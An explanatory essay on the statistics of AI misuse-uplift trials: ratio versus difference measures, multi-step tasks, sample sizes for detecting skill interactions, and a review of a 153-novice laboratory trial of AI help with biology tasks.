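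A ratio of success rates also has a maximum that depends on skill. A group that succeeds 40% of the time unaided can't have a U above 2.5, because its success rate can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. No group with an unaided success rate above 20% could reach that value, and none of the ratios in their table does. A trial just large enough to detect a fivefold rise could easily miss a doubling.

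When the human alone scores zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable of the task into a viable threat, and think it warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This concern is reasonable because a first success may matter more than a faster or better one. But whether someone has zero successes in a trial depends partly on luck.

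The ratio U can depend heavily on one or two people in the control arm. Suppose that six of 40 people with the model succeed. If nobody in a control arm of 40 succeeds, U is infinite. If one person succeeds, U is 6, and if two do, it is 3. The risk difference changes much less, from 15 percentage points to 12.5 and then 10.

A model that provides no uplift can also raise the flag. If 2.5% of people would succeed with or without the model, and each arm has 40 people, there is about a 23% chance that somebody in the treatment arm succeeds and nobody in the control arm does. With 400 people in each arm, this would almost never happen. False flags are therefore most likely in small trials of hard tasks, and misuse trials are often small and their tasks hard. The ratio is also infinite whether a model raises success from 0% to 1% or from 0% to 90%. Publishing the number of successes in each arm,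 with an upper limit on the control arm's true success rate, would convey the possibility of a new capability without these problems.

Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, while the rise in accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% is a risk ratio of about 3.4. The two are fairly close because accuracy was low. In a group that was right 40% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to about 73%, which is less than double.

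### Choosing between ratios and differences

The difference between success rates with and without the model shows how many extra successes the model adds for a given number of attempts. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people if given to that group and five if given to the second. Likewise, if 100 novices and 100 trained people attempted the task in the first illustration, the model would add four successes among the novices and 20 among the trained people. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours the difference scale for assessing interaction, partly because of its importance for public health.

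The overall difference is also the average of the groups' differences, weighted by group size, but the overall risk ratio is not an average of this kind. If half the participants are novices, success rises from 20.5% to 32.5% overall, a risk ratio of about 1.6. The average of the groups' ratios, 5 for novices and 1.5 for trained people, is 3.25. The overall ratio is close to the trained people's because they account for nearly all the successes without the model. A developer who published only the overall ratio would hide a fivefold rise among novices.

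The main argument for ratios is that they may carry over better to new settings. Colnet and colleagues describe a blood pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients at mild risk and in those at moderate risk. The absolute reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. A doctor could reasonably apply the 40% to a patient at another level of risk, but neither absolute figure would fit. In misuse research, a real attack may be far harder than the trial's substitute task. If trained people succeed 40% of the time in the trial but would succeed 0.4% of the time in reality, a 20-point uplift probably won't carry over, but a ratio of 1.5 might.

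The evidence is mixed on whether ratios are generally more stable. VanderWeele and Knol cite a comparison of 125 medical meta-analyses, in which effects varied detectably between studies in 47% of cases when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that this gap may arise because tests on the difference scale are better at detecting variation. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) argues that odds ratios seem naturally more constant only because people find some ways of setting up the comparison more natural than others.

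VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both the additive scale (differences) and the multiplicative scale (ratios). For misuse, the difference should count for more when the test task is close to the real one, because it translates directly into a number of successful attacks. When the task is only a distant substitute, neither measure can be safely applied to real attacks, partly because real attacks have many steps.

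### Tasks with several steps

Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and nobody gets a second try. Suppose also that the model raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7, and a trained person's from 0.8 to 0.9. At each step, the novice gains 20 percentage points and the trained person gains 10, so the model is a substitute for skill.

The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of completing one step raised to the fifth power. For novices it rises from 0.5⁵, or 3%, to 0.7⁵, or 17%. For trained people it rises from 0.8⁵, or 33%, to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over the whole task, trained people gain 26 percentage points and novices gain 14, so the model complements skill.

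An improvement at one step matters only if the person gets through all the others. Novices usually fail at another step, which wastes most of their improvement. Raising the success rate at every step by one percentage point adds about 0.65 points to a novice's chance of finishing and about 2.6 points to a trained person's.

The number of steps therefore determines which group appears to gain more:

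| Number of steps (illustration) | Novices | Novices' gain | Trained people | Trained people's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 70% | 20 points | 80% to 90% | 10 points |
| 3 | 12.5% to 34.3% | 21.8 points | 51.2% to 72.9% | 21.7 points |
| 5 | 3.1% to 16.8% | 13.7 points | 32.8% to 59.0% | 26.3 points |
| 10 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 2.7 points | 10.7% to 34.9% | 24.1 points |

With the same model and the same people, a one-step trial would show that novices gain most, a three-step trial would show almost no difference in gains, and a ten-step trial would show that the model hardly helps novices.

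Risk ratios keep the groups in the same order because the ratio for the whole task is the ratio for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. For five steps, it is 1.4⁵, or 5.4, for novices and 1.125⁵, or 1.8, for trained people. This is one reason to use ratios when studying how a process works. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, makes a similar case for a multiplicative model when causes act in successive stages. But the size of the ratio depends on the number of steps, so a ratio from a short substitute task would not apply to a longer attack.

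The result depends on each of the simplifying assumptions. For example, if everyone could try each step twice, novices' chance of completing a step would be 0.75 without the model and 0.91 with it, and trained people's would be 0.96 and 0.99. The model would then raise novices' chance of completing all five steps by 39 percentage points and trained people's by 14, which reverses the result again. Attackers with time and materials can often retry, but those who risk detection or have scarce materials may not be able to.

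Novices also differ from one another. If half of them had a 0.2 chance of success at each step and half had 0.8, the average per step would still be 0.5, but 16% of them would complete all five steps without the model, compared with 3% if every novice had a 0.5 chance. Multiplying a group's average success rates therefore understates how many of its members would finish.

A model may also help with some steps and not with others. Suppose one of the five steps depends on manual skill, and novices succeed at it 10% of the time with or without the model. Even with the same improvement at the other four steps, their chance of finishing rises only from 0.6% to 2.4%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a similar gap between partial and complete success. A larger share of participants with AI models got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but only 5.2% of them completed the core sequence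 of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control arm.

### Floors and ceilings

The limits of a marking scheme can also produce interactions. Suppose a model improves everyone's performance by 3 marks, but the scheme records only scores from 0 to 10. On an easy task, novices go from 4 to 7. Experts would go from 9 to 12, but the scheme records 10, so they appear to gain only 1 mark. The regression gives d = −2, which looks like substitution.

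On a harder task, where everyone performs 7 marks worse, experts go from 2 to 5 with the model. Novices improve from −3 to 0, but the scheme records 0 both times. Now d = +3, which looks like complementarity. The model helps everyone equally in both cases, and the sign of d depends only on the difficulty of the task.

Rohrer and Arslan demonstrate the ceiling effect with simulated data in which two groups respond identically, but a cap on the scores creates a false interaction. A regression that treats the top score as "this or higher" removes the false interaction. *Ubiquitous bias and false discovery due to model misspecification* (2022) also finds that ordinary linear models produce spurious interactions when a scale cuts scores off, and recommends that every study of interactions examine how its outcome is distributed. The statistical correction, however, relies on an assumption about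 how performance varies beyond the cap, where there are no data.

A person who already succeeds at a task 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points on it, but that limit may not apply to a harder task. Experts who find a trial's substitute task easy may have plenty of room to improve at the real one, so this ceiling can make a model look safer in expert hands than it is. A floor, where nearly all novices fail, can also make a model look too safe in their hands if the success rate misses progress that more time would turn into success.

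Avoiding floor and ceiling effects is better than correcting for them afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists them among the things researchers should consider when judging the practical significance of a result. A pilot study can show whether either group is likely to score near the top or bottom. When skill varies widely, a single task may not suit everyone, because one that novices sometimes complete unaided may be trivial for specialists. Researchers can then give both groups the same set of tasks, ranging from easy to hard. If they gave novices the easy tasks and specialists the hard ones, they could not separate the effect of skill on uplift from the effect of difficulty.

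## Why subgroup effects need much larger samples

To test whether a model helps trained people more than novices, a trial has to estimate the difference in uplift between the two groups, which is the coefficient d in the regression equation. That takes many more people than estimating the average effect. An estimate's standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, and it shrinks as the trial grows.

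Suppose a trial divides n people equally between two arms, and half the people in each arm are trained. Let s be the standard deviation of the results, which measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error, and the rest is addition:

- The mean of k people's results has a variance of s²/k. Each arm has n/2 people, so its mean has a variance of 2s²/n.
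- The average effect is the difference between the two arm means. Their variances add up to 4s²/n, so the standard error is 2s/√n.
- The gap is the trained people's uplift minus the novices' uplift. It uses four means, each from n/4 people and each with a variance of 4s²/n. These add up to 16s²/n, so the standard error is 4s/√n.

The gap therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

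### Four times or sixteen times the sample

Power is the probability that a study detects a true effect of a given size. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 plus 0.84 to allow for estimates that fall short of the true effect by chance. Athey and Imbens calculate the minimum sample size from the size of the effect, the spread of the results, the share of people treated, the significance threshold and the power.

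*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing an interaction, here the gap in the model's effect between skill groups, takes about four times the sample needed to test the model's average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a figure of sixteen times in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Both figures use the same standard errors but assume gaps of different sizes. The standard error of the gap is twice that of the average effect, so if the gap is as large as the average effect, testing it takes four times the sample. Gelman assumes a gap half as large, which multiplies the required sample by four again.

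Gelman gave three cases in a follow-up, *"You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction," explained* (2023). The average effect is 20 in each of them:

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Gap | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

The general rule is 4 × (average effect / gap)². A third figure, from the statistics blog Data Colada, uses the effect in the original group as its baseline instead of an average over both groups. A researcher finds an effect in 100 people, then runs a second study to show that some condition weakens it. If the condition removes 70% of the effect, the second study needs 800 people, eight times as many, for the same power.

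The same choice arises in the regression equation from the previous section, where novices have a skill of 0 and b is the uplift among novices only. Since b comes from half the participants, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the average effect. In the software output, the standard error of the interaction, d, will then be only about 1.4 times that of b, which makes the interaction seem to need a smaller sample than it does.

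Gelman chose his ratio with medicine and psychology in mind, where he expects a treatment's effect to differ between groups, but not by much. Uplift might vary more. In the hypothetical trial B, novices gained nothing and trained people gained 50 points, so the gap was five times the average effect. A trial of about 125 people, only 25 of them trained, would have 80% power to detect that gap. But a trial designed to detect a gap that large would probably miss a more moderate one.

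### A trial of 150 people

Suppose a trial has 150 people, roughly as many as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and success rates near 10%. For a pass-or-fail outcome, s is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The standard error of the average effect is 0.6/√150, or 4.9 percentage points, and that of the gap is 9.8 points. The trial would therefore have 80% power to detect an average effect of about 14 points, or a gap of about 27.

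A 27-point gap is very large when success is this rare. For example, the model would produce that gap if it raised trained people's success rate from 5% to 32% and left novices' rate at 5%. Each of the four groups has 37 or 38 people and about four successes, so one more success changes a group's rate by nearly 3 points. The trial would need about 1,130 people to detect a 10-point gap.

These figures assume that half the participants are trained. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives a formula for other splits, using patients with and without a biomarker. If a share r of participants is trained, detecting a gap in uplift between trained and untrained participants as large as the average effect takes 1/(r(1 − r)) times the sample needed to detect the average effect. The multiplier is lowest, at 4, for an even split, and is about 11 when one participant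 in ten is trained.

| Trained share (illustration, 150 people) | Trained people per arm | Standard error of the gap | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 or 38 | 9.8 points | 27 points |
| 30% | 22 or 23 | 10.7 points | 30 points |
| 20% | 15 | 12.2 points | 34 points |
| 10% | 7 or 8 | 16.3 points | 46 points |

The last row is optimistic, because the normal approximation behind it is poor with only seven or eight trained people per arm, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The trained people in either arm might easily have no successes. Adding novices barely helps, because with 15 trained people the standard error would still be about 15 points even if the number of novices were unlimited.

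### False findings, inflated findings and missed ones

A trial that records ten characteristics can test ten interactions. If the model helps everyone equally and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty tests it is 64%. A single characteristic such as skill can also be tested in several ways, since an analyst can divide people at the median test score, at the top quarter, or by whether they have ever worked in a laboratory. Data Colada describes a hypothetical researcher whose main result is not significant, and who then gets a significant one by splitting the sample at the median of the participants' fathers' ages.

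The usual protection is to name the subgroups before seeing the data, as the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend, and to label any other subgroup analysis exploratory. Researchers can also set a stricter p-value threshold for significance. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests and an overall threshold of 5%, each test needs a p-value below 0.005. A stricter threshold reduces power, which was already low.

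Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the 150-person trial, an estimated gap is significant only if it exceeds 19 points. If the true gap is 10 points, fewer than one trial in five will detect it, and the significant estimates in the right direction will average about 24 points. More generally, Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for its main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and that the significant estimates of that interaction average more than three times its true size. A few will have the wrong sign. Anyone who reads only the significant findings will conclude that skill matters a great deal, and may be wrong about which group gains more.

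The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant interaction as evidence of equal effects. Suppose the 150-person trial estimates that trained people gain 5 points more than novices, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 24 points. The data are compatible with equal uplift, a large advantage for trained people, or a substantial advantage for novices.

Researchers often test each group separately and compare which gains are significant. Suppose novices gain 14 points and trained people gain 7, each with a standard error of 6.9. The novices' gain is just significant and the trained people's is not, so a paper might report that the model helps only novices. But the difference is 7 points with a standard error of 9.8, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time if the true gains were equal. According to Data Colada, this mistake is probably one reason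 so many small studies have reported interactions. The *Principles and Guidelines* call for testing the interaction term itself.

### Sample sizes in practice

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110. With that many participants, split evenly by skill, and success rates near 10%, the smallest difference in uplift between the skill groups that a study could detect with 80% power is about 32 percentage points.

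Published misuse studies are often smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of AI models on harmful tasks, four of which do not give a sample size. Of the other five, four had 24, 30, 62 and 100 participants, and one had 15 teams. The study with 24 participants had eight per condition, so splitting each condition into two skill levels would leave about four people in each group.

The smallest trials may not be meant for this kind of inference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with a model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about half the time if the model had no effect. The paper argues that such studies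 should aim for detailed description instead of formal hypothesis tests, because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation.

It also argues that a varied group of participants is desirable, since the aim is to learn how different people work with AI, but that getting enough observations from a very varied group takes much larger samples, which may not be feasible. For uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, it suggests a treatment arm of at least 100, which would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one such case. An arm that size may be enough to show that the uplift can occur, but it is far too small to compare how often it occurs among novices and trained people.

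Deciding which users a safeguard should target requires a comparison between groups, and five people per arm are too few for that, however carefully they are observed. Describing what ten people do is still useful because it can reveal that a model invents controls that a machine does not have, which no significance test would show.

### Designs that sharpen the comparison

Stratified randomisation, which assigns people at random within each skill level, prevents unlucky splits. If 15 trained people are each assigned by coin toss, there is about a 12% chance of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 4. An 11 to 4 split raises the standard error of the trained group's uplift by 13% compared with an even one. Stratification is worth doing because it avoids this and takes little effort, but it does not change the basic standard error of 4s/√n.

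Oversampling trained people does more, cutting the sample needed by nearly two thirds when their share rises from one in ten to half. If a trained person costs four times as much as a novice, the cheapest design recruits two novices for every trained person, and its multiplier is 4.5, compared with 4 for an even split. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied the use of AI in law and recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

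If researchers measure skill on a continuous scale, they can reduce the sample they need by recruiting from its extremes. Suppose scores on a 20-mark test have a standard deviation of 4. Taking half the participants from people who scored about 4 and half from people who scored about 16 raises the standard deviation to 6 and cuts the sample needed to estimate a straight-line trend by more than half. Conversely, *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from MRC CBU, a Cambridge brain research unit, notes that selecting people on one variable narrows its range, which reduces the power to detect an interaction. A trial that admits only people with similar training therefore estimates the average effect more precisely, but makes it nearly impossible to see how the effect differs with skill.

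A trial that recruits only beginners and specialists can't detect whether students, whose skill falls in between, gain more than either group. Its overall average also reflects a mix of skill levels that exists nowhere outside the trial, so researchers would have to reweight it before applying it to anyone else.

#### Crossover designs

A crossover trial reduces the sample needed more than any other change to the design. Each participant does one task with the model and another without it, in random order. Comparing each person's two results removes stable differences between people, such as general ability. The sample needed is multiplied by (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two results. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to a quarter, for both the average effect and the gap. The 150-person trial could then detect a gap of about 14 points instead of 27.

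The weakness of testing each person both with and without the model is carry-over, where the first task changes how someone performs on the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for a medicine to leave the body, but people do not unlearn what a model has taught them. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time without a model and 30% with it, but those who had the model first then succeed 20% of the time on their own. If half the novices had the model first, the average unaided rate is 15%, so the measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20.

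Carry-over can also create a false interaction. If specialists' uplift is also 20 points but they learn nothing from the model, the trial will measure their uplift correctly and show a 5-point gap between groups that gain equally. This bias is likely when comparing novices with specialists, because novices probably learn more from a model. Using two unrelated tasks reduces carry-over but doesn't remove it, since general habits such as checking a result carry over too. Researchers can check for the bias by analysing the first task alone, which is an ordinary randomised trial, but they then lose the extra precision.

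People must also agree to work without a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a study of software developers in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They think this biased the measured speed-up downwards, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up. If refusal is more common at some skill levels than at others, it will also distort the measured gap in uplift between those levels.

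Comparing two models avoids this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor, but it does not measure uplift over conventional tools.

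### Getting more from each participant

A pass-or-fail outcome discards information, and it discards the most when few people pass. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and only the top 10% pass. A model that improves everyone's performance by 0.2 standard deviations raises the pass rate by about 4 points. The standard deviation of the pass-or-fail outcome is about 32 points, so the effect is 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 on a graded score. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the pass-or-fail trial needs nearly three times as many people.

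The Los Alamos paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommends dividing the task into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and recording mistakes and times as well as completion. Data on later steps then comes from every participant, not just the few who would have reached them. But five segments from one person give less information than one segment from each of five people, because someone who is careless in one segment tends to be careless in the next. If results on different segments have a correlation of 0.4, using five segments per person instead of one improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants. Statistics alone cannot show whether partial progress predicts success at the whole task.

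Baseline adjustment uses a measure taken before the trial, such as performance on a similar task, to explain some of the variation in results. If the baseline has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome within each group, adjusting for it removes a quarter of the variance, so the trial needs a quarter fewer people. The gain is smaller when the same baseline is used to divide people into novices and trained users, because that division already explains some of the variation. It is even smaller for a rare pass-or-fail outcome, which no baseline predicts well.

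Even together, these measures leave a 150-person trial too small. Without earlier evidence, the *Principles and Guidelines* suggest planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a graded outcome and a good baseline, an ordinary two-arm trial of 150 people can detect a gap between subgroup effects of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is at least twice that average effect.

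### Partial pooling and combined trials

Partial pooling estimates several group effects together and pulls noisy estimates towards the common average. Suppose a 150-person trial divides people into four skill levels and estimates uplift of 0, 5, 12 and 23 points, each with a standard error of 9.8. The average is 10. Suppose also that the true effects differ between levels with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each group's estimate then keeps the following share of its distance from the average:

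5² / (5² + 9.8²) = 0.21

The pooled estimates are about 8, 9, 10 and 13 points. Under this assumption, the top group's 23 points was mostly luck, and pooling corrects for it. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 does not generally apply to pooled estimates, because it describes the power of ordinary significance tests.

The result depends on the assumed 5 points. With 10 points, the estimates would be about 5, 7, 11 and 17. Researchers can estimate this figure from a large dataset, but not from four noisy groups. The four raw estimates here have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what chance alone would produce if the true effects were identical. Researchers therefore need a prior distribution, based on information from outside the trial, for how much the effects are likely to vary. In a blog discussion, *Statistical significance, practical significance, and interactions* (2015),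 Gelman agreed that informative priors can be important when data are weak and called it a mistake that his textbook had not said so.

Pooling can also understate the danger of misuse. If trained people really do gain 23 points, the pooled estimate of 13 is too low. Publishing the raw estimates and the prior next to the pooled estimates lets readers apply a different assumption.

The surest way to get more information is to add more people, which researchers could do by pooling data across trials. Combining ten trials of 150 people each would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 3 points, small enough to detect a gap of about 9. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend that researchers share participant-level data and report results by pre-specified characteristics. Individual records are much more useful here than published averages because analysts can use them to compare novices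 and trained people within each trial and then combine the gaps. With averages alone, higher uplift in trials with more skilled participants might be due to skill, but it might equally be due to an easier task or a better model.

Pooling trials only works if they measured skill in compatible ways, and models change so quickly that ten trials may have tested ten different ones. Some results may also be unavailable, since three of the 16 studies covered in interviews by Paskov and colleagues were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns.

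Adding outside data to a trial can produce misleading results if the data are merged carelessly. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) simulated a trial that borrowed 1,000 outside participants whose outcomes followed a different pattern from the trial's. Pooling the two datasets in a regression produced too many false positives. Two methods designed for such mismatches kept the false positive rate at 5% and raised the power to detect an effect modifier by about 10 to 20 percentage points. A gain of that size is useful for a trial that starts with 60% power, but a trial that starts with 10% would still be badly underpowered.

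### Causal forests and meta-learners

Machine learning offers ways to estimate τ(x), the average uplift among people with characteristics x, without choosing subgroups in advance. Meta-learners are recipes that turn ordinary prediction programs into estimators of τ(x). Three common ones work as follows:

- The S-learner trains a single program to predict success from a person's characteristics and whether she has the model. It then predicts her result with access switched on and with access switched off, and subtracts.
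- The T-learner trains one program on the treatment arm and another on the control arm. For any person, it subtracts the control program's prediction from the treatment program's.
- The X-learner starts with the T-learner's two programs and uses each to fill in the potential outcome missing from the other arm. This gives every participant a rough individual effect, and further programs then learn how those effects depend on characteristics.

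These methods work poorly in a small trial. With 100 people split evenly between two arms and a 10% success rate, each arm has about five successes. A T-learner must use those few successes to estimate, separately for each arm, how success depends on skill, education, age and everything else in X. It then subtracts one prediction from the other, and their errors do not cancel. An S-learner may instead ignore access, because access predicts success less well than skill does, and so estimate no uplift for anyone.

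A causal forest searches directly for groups with different uplift. It builds many decision trees, each in four steps:

1. The program draws a random subsample of the participants and divides it in half.
2. In one half, it tries different characteristics and cut-offs, and chooses the split that makes uplift differ most between the two sides.
3. It splits each side again in the same way, and stops when the groups, called leaves, become too small.
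4. It sorts the other half of the subsample into these leaves and calculates the uplift in each, as the success rate with the model minus the rate without it.

The forest then combines hundreds or thousands of trees, so a person's estimated uplift depends most on the participants who often share a leaf with her. Using different people to choose the splits and to estimate the effects is called honesty. It prevents a split that looked good by luck from also inflating the estimate.

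With 100 people, a subsample might contain 50, with 25 used to choose the splits and 25 to estimate the effects. A tree with four leaves then has about six people per leaf for estimation, three with the model and three without. If 10% of people succeed, about half the leaves contain no successes, and the standard error of the estimated effect in each leaf is around 24 percentage points. Growing thousands of trees smooths the result, but all the trees reuse the same 100 people and the same ten or so successes.

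Omitting honesty saves data but gives up its protection. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) tested meta-learners built on random forests in simulations and omitted honesty to avoid shrinking the effective sample further. Some methods also do not provide valid uncertainty estimates. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* excluded the T-learner, among others, from its power comparison because the T-learner does not support inference about the estimated τ(x).

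These tools are most useful in trials with thousands of people and many characteristics, when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. In a small trial, a conservatively tuned forest will probably estimate nearly the same uplift for everyone, which a reader could mistake for evidence that skill makes no difference. Testing a single interaction with skill, chosen beforehand, makes better use of 100 people because it uses all the data to estimate one number.

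### Missed dangers and false alarms

The significance threshold matters a great deal because small trials can show so little. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that novel claims about AI's effects reach p < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because the field is young, researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues instead keep the significance threshold at 0.05 and ask for at least 95% power, arguing that overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, with raw and corrected p-values reported side by side, because strict corrections can hide real risks.

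The two proposals need almost the same number of people. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 at 80% power multiplies the sample by 1.7, and keeping 0.05 but raising the power to 95% requires about the same increase. However, the extra people prevent different errors. In a trial large enough to satisfy Vaccaro and colleagues, a threshold of 0.05 misses 5% of real effects of the target size and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, while a threshold of 0.005 misses 21% and raises a false alarm for 0.5%.

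Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and ten are dangerous. The lenient threshold prevents 1.6 missed dangers but adds about four false alarms, so it is better if a missed danger is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, a missed danger must be more than about 27 times as bad. Missing a model that could help someone cause a pandemic seems worse than that, since a false alarm usually means a delayed release or an unnecessary safeguard.

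For release decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues therefore have the stronger case, especially for the small trials that evaluators run. At a threshold of 0.005, the 150-person trial would miss a 27-point gap half the time. The *Principles and Guidelines* themselves advise reading p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, which rules out treating a p-value of 0.02 as a sign that a model is safe.

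A lenient significance threshold is harder to defend when an analyst tests many subgroups, because ten tests at 0.05 will find at least one difference in 40% of trials even if uplift is the same for everyone. A sensible compromise is to use a lenient test to decide whether to run a second trial, which would recruit enough people from the flagged group to test the difference. The *Principles and Guidelines* leave room for this, since they allow a less strict threshold for direct replications.

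The two sides largely agree on how to test claims of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance, and the *Principles and Guidelines* suggest considering one. This standard is hard to meet for the skill gap. A trial with 150 people and a 10% success rate that found exactly equal uplift in both groups could rule out only gaps larger than 16 percentage points. It would need about 4,900 people, roughly the size of the largest study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 5 points when the true gap is zero.

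## A laboratory trial of 153 novices and its search for subgroups

Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. They also tested whether uplift depended on participants' biology experience, reasoning ability or familiarity with AI models, and found no significant differences. But with 153 participants, nearly all of them beginners, the trial could have detected only very large differences.

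### How the trial worked

Applicants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff trained them in safety but taught them no biology. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting exercise and a measurement task. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

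Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to an arm. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, textbooks, forums and videos, but a firewall blocked AI models and the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the treatment arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

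Participants in both arms followed the rules closely. In an exit survey, four people in the control arm reported occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. In the treatment arm, only two people never used a model, and both dropped out within 48 hours. The effect of using a model is therefore almost the same as the effect of having access to one.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled those from both arms together before other staff tested them against fixed criteria, such as the share of cells still alive.

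### The average effect

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this substantially. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

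The treatment arm had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm (P = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But people attended these sessions after they were assigned to an arm, so selecting them by attendance could bias the comparison.

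Hong and colleagues then used partial pooling to combine the five tasks, a step they added after seeing the results. They estimate that models multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, provided the statistical model is right. For the core tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site quotes this second interval in its summary, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, but it belongs to the 1.32 ratio and not to the 1.4-fold figure. Mid-2025 models most likely helped novices modestly, though no effect remains plausible.

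### Tests for differences between participants

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, far too few to divide into subgroups. Successes at assembling DNA, producing a virus and the measurement task were also scarce. Hong and colleagues therefore ran their subgroup tests only on growing cells, where 95 of the 153 participants succeeded. They used logistic regressions with an interaction between model access and each characteristic:

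| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with AI models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

They specified these three tests in an analysis plan, which they registered after the trial had started but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. The plan did not include their tests of model usage and YouTube searches. They label all the subgroup results exploratory.

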